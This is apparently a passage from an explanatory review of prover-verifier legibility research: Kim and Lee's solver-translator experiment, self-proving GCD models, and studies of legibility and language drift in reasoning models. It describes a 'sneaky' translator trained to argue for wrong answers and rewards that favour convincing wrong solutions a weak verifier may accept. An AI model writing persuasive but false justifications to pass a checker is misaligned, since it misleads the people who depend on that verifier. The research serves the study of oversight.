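Kim and Lee tested this idea with small open models. They trained a solver, Llama-2-7b-chat, on grade-school problems, rewarding only correct answers, and then held its solutions fixed. A second copy of Llama, the translator, learned to rewrite each solution for a verifier based on Qwen2-1.5B. In its faithful role, the translator had to keep the solver's answer and make the solution convincing. In its sneaky role, it received the correct answer and had to argue for a different one.

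For comparison, they trained an ordinary prover by a method close to the original one. The table gives accuracy on 1,024 test problems.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so almost no accuracy was lost. This was partly because the translator's prompt included the solver's final answer and an instruction to end with it. Writing an explanation that lets a reader check the answer is harder, and Kim and Lee did not test this with people.

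One of Kim and Lee's examples gives reason for doubt. A library lends 42 books one day and three times as many the next, and the problem asks for the total. Before training, the translator worked out that the second day's figure was 126 and added 42 to get 168. After eight rounds, it still found 126 but gave the answer as 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator's solution has the same two steps but gives the answer as 126. To tell which answer is right, a reader has to do the addition, which neither solution includes. Kim and Lee describe the trained translator's version as shorter and more direct, but here it is also harder to check. One example doesn't show how often training removed a necessary step.

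Their theorem concerns an idealized game in which the verifier commits to a way of scoring and the translators then respond as well as they can. The game is in equilibrium exactly when the faithful translator always keeps the solver's answer and the verifier is complete and sound. Completeness means accepting the translator's solution whenever the answer is right, so the solver is allowed to make mistakes. But the proof assumes that the verifier could be a perfect judge of right and wrong answers. Such a verifier would not need an explanation, so the theorem does not show that a weak verifier can learn to use one.

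The translator is also trained to make the solver's wrong answers convincing. For each solver answer, training compares four translations. If the answer is wrong, a faithful translation with a below-average verifier score gets a reward of −2. One with an above-average score loses only the number of standard deviations by which it exceeds the average, which is at most about 1.7 with four translations. The reward therefore favours the more convincing translations even when the answer is wrong, and the solver was wrong on 43% of the test problems. In the idealized game the verifier would catch all of these wrong answers, but Kim and Lee do not report how many the real verifier caught.

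They also suggest that the ordinary prover may have scored low because it had to write its solution straight away, whereas the translator could read a completed attempt first. The prover in the original study had the same handicap, so the tax may have come from a lack of preliminary reasoning rather than from combining two goals in one model. To test this, a developer could let an ordinary prover reason in private and show the verifier only the solution it writes afterwards. If its accuracy matched the solver's, a separate translator would be unnecessary. The ordinary prover in this experiment was also a weak baseline, achieving only 27% of the solver's gain, compared with half in the original study.

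### Models that attach a proof

We can never be sure that a trained verifier won't be fooled by a new trick. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by using a fixed verifier that has been proved sound, which means it won't accept a wrong answer from any model, however that model was trained.

Their example is the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers, the largest number that divides both. For 30 and 42, it is 6. As a proof, the model supplies two more numbers, 3 and −2, and the verifier confirms that 6 divides both 30 and 42 and that

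3 × 30 − 2 × 42 = 6

Any number that divides both 30 and 42 also divides 3 × 30 − 2 × 42, which equals 6, so it cannot be larger than 6. A wrong answer such as 3 would fail because every such combination of 30 and 42 is a multiple of 6.

Amit and colleagues trained a very small model, with about 6 million parameters, on numbers up to 10,000, using examples of accepted proofs instead of reinforcement learning.

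| Training | Right answers | Right answers with an accepted proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | None |
| Answers and proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Answers, proofs and intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.7% |

The intermediate steps came from Euclid's algorithm, the standard method for finding the divisor and the two extra numbers. The model wrote these steps out before its proof, and the verifier never saw them. This supports the idea that working in private helps a model produce something checkable, although the task is much simpler than a word problem. Accuracy fell by only about one percentage point.

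The middle row also shows why accuracy alone is a poor measure of a system that has to convince a checker. The model was right 98.8% of the time, but 38.5% of all its answers were right and unproved, so someone who used only proved answers would have had to discard them. Kim and Lee's 56.9% has the same limitation, because it counts right answers whether or not the verifier accepted the explanation.

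### Legibility in stronger models

By 2026, much stronger models still often failed to turn a good method into an accepted proof. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 100 tasks with fixed verifiers, including Lean and Dafny. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 62 on average over three runs, and the smaller GPT-5.6 Terra passed 41. On 40 tasks that required several exchanges with the verifier, Sol found the right method but failed to deliver a valid proof in eight cases, and Terra in seven. Some of the failures came from mishandling the exchange or running out of time.

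Advice on procedure, such as keeping a record of the verifier's messages and saving time for the final submission, raised Terra's passes on these 40 tasks from 9 to 14. General hints about the mathematics did not raise the total, although more runs failed despite a broadly correct approach. Presenting a proof is therefore partly a separate skill from finding one, which suggests that training it separately could help. The study tested finished models and did not train them to be legible.

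Accurate models don't necessarily produce reasoning that weaker ones can use. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, gave small models the opening portions of 84,000 pieces of reasoning by 12 open models and measured how often the small models then reached the right answer. More accurate models tended to write reasoning that helped the small models less, though the correlation was weak (−0.39). GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 but its reasoning ranked 11th for usefulness, while Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked third for accuracy and first for usefulness. Kimi's result shows that a model can be both accurate and useful to weaker ones, and the 12 models differ in too many ways for the correlation to show that improving one quality reduces the other.

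In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) prove that a reward for final answers lets a model's language drift arbitrarily far from human language, and that any limit on this drift also limits the reward the model can earn. Their measure of drift covers the final answer as well as the working, so a model that stops making a mistake people often make has drifted, however plainly it writes. The second result therefore does not show that a legibility tax is unavoidable. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift in their theorem can come entirely from the answers, and they do not establish how much drift a practical task requires. They do cite a practical case of a legibility tax, in which a penalty for mixing languages made DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning more readable but reduced its performance.

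### What separation can fix

Separating the solver from the translator should help when a right answer has a clear justification that the solver did not write down, as often happens in grade-school mathematics. The solver can try five methods and leave messy notes, and the translator needs only the one derivation that works. The translator may even have to supply that derivation itself, because a rewarded answer can be a guess, like the formula for the longest tour in the section on final answers. An explanation that keeps the solver's answer therefore may not show how the solver found it, but a reader who can check every step does not need to know.

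Separation cannot help when there is no justification the checker could follow. Kirchner and colleagues give the example of recognizing a face, which people do easily but can't explain well enough for someone else to check. A translator rewarded for convincing the verifier might still write a confident paragraph about the shape of the nose. A sound verifier will reject that paragraph and the right answer with it, while an unsound one may accept equally fluent paragraphs about the wrong person.

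A checker can sometimes follow an exchange with a prover when it could not follow a written proof. Shu and colleagues include the problem of showing that two networks of points and lines differ in structure, not just in how their points are labelled. Nobody knows a short written proof that works for every such pair. But the checker can secretly pick one of the two networks, shuffle its labels and ask the prover which one it was. A strong enough prover can always tell if the networks differ in structure, but can only guess if they don't. It would guess right 23 times in a row about once in 8 million attempts. A translator that could only rewrite the solver's solution could not provide this kind of evidence.

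Even with a good translator, the developer has to decide what to do with right answers that the verifier rejects. Withholding them favours questions and methods with simple explanations. If the developer also trains the solver on the verifier's verdicts, the solver may again lose accuracy.
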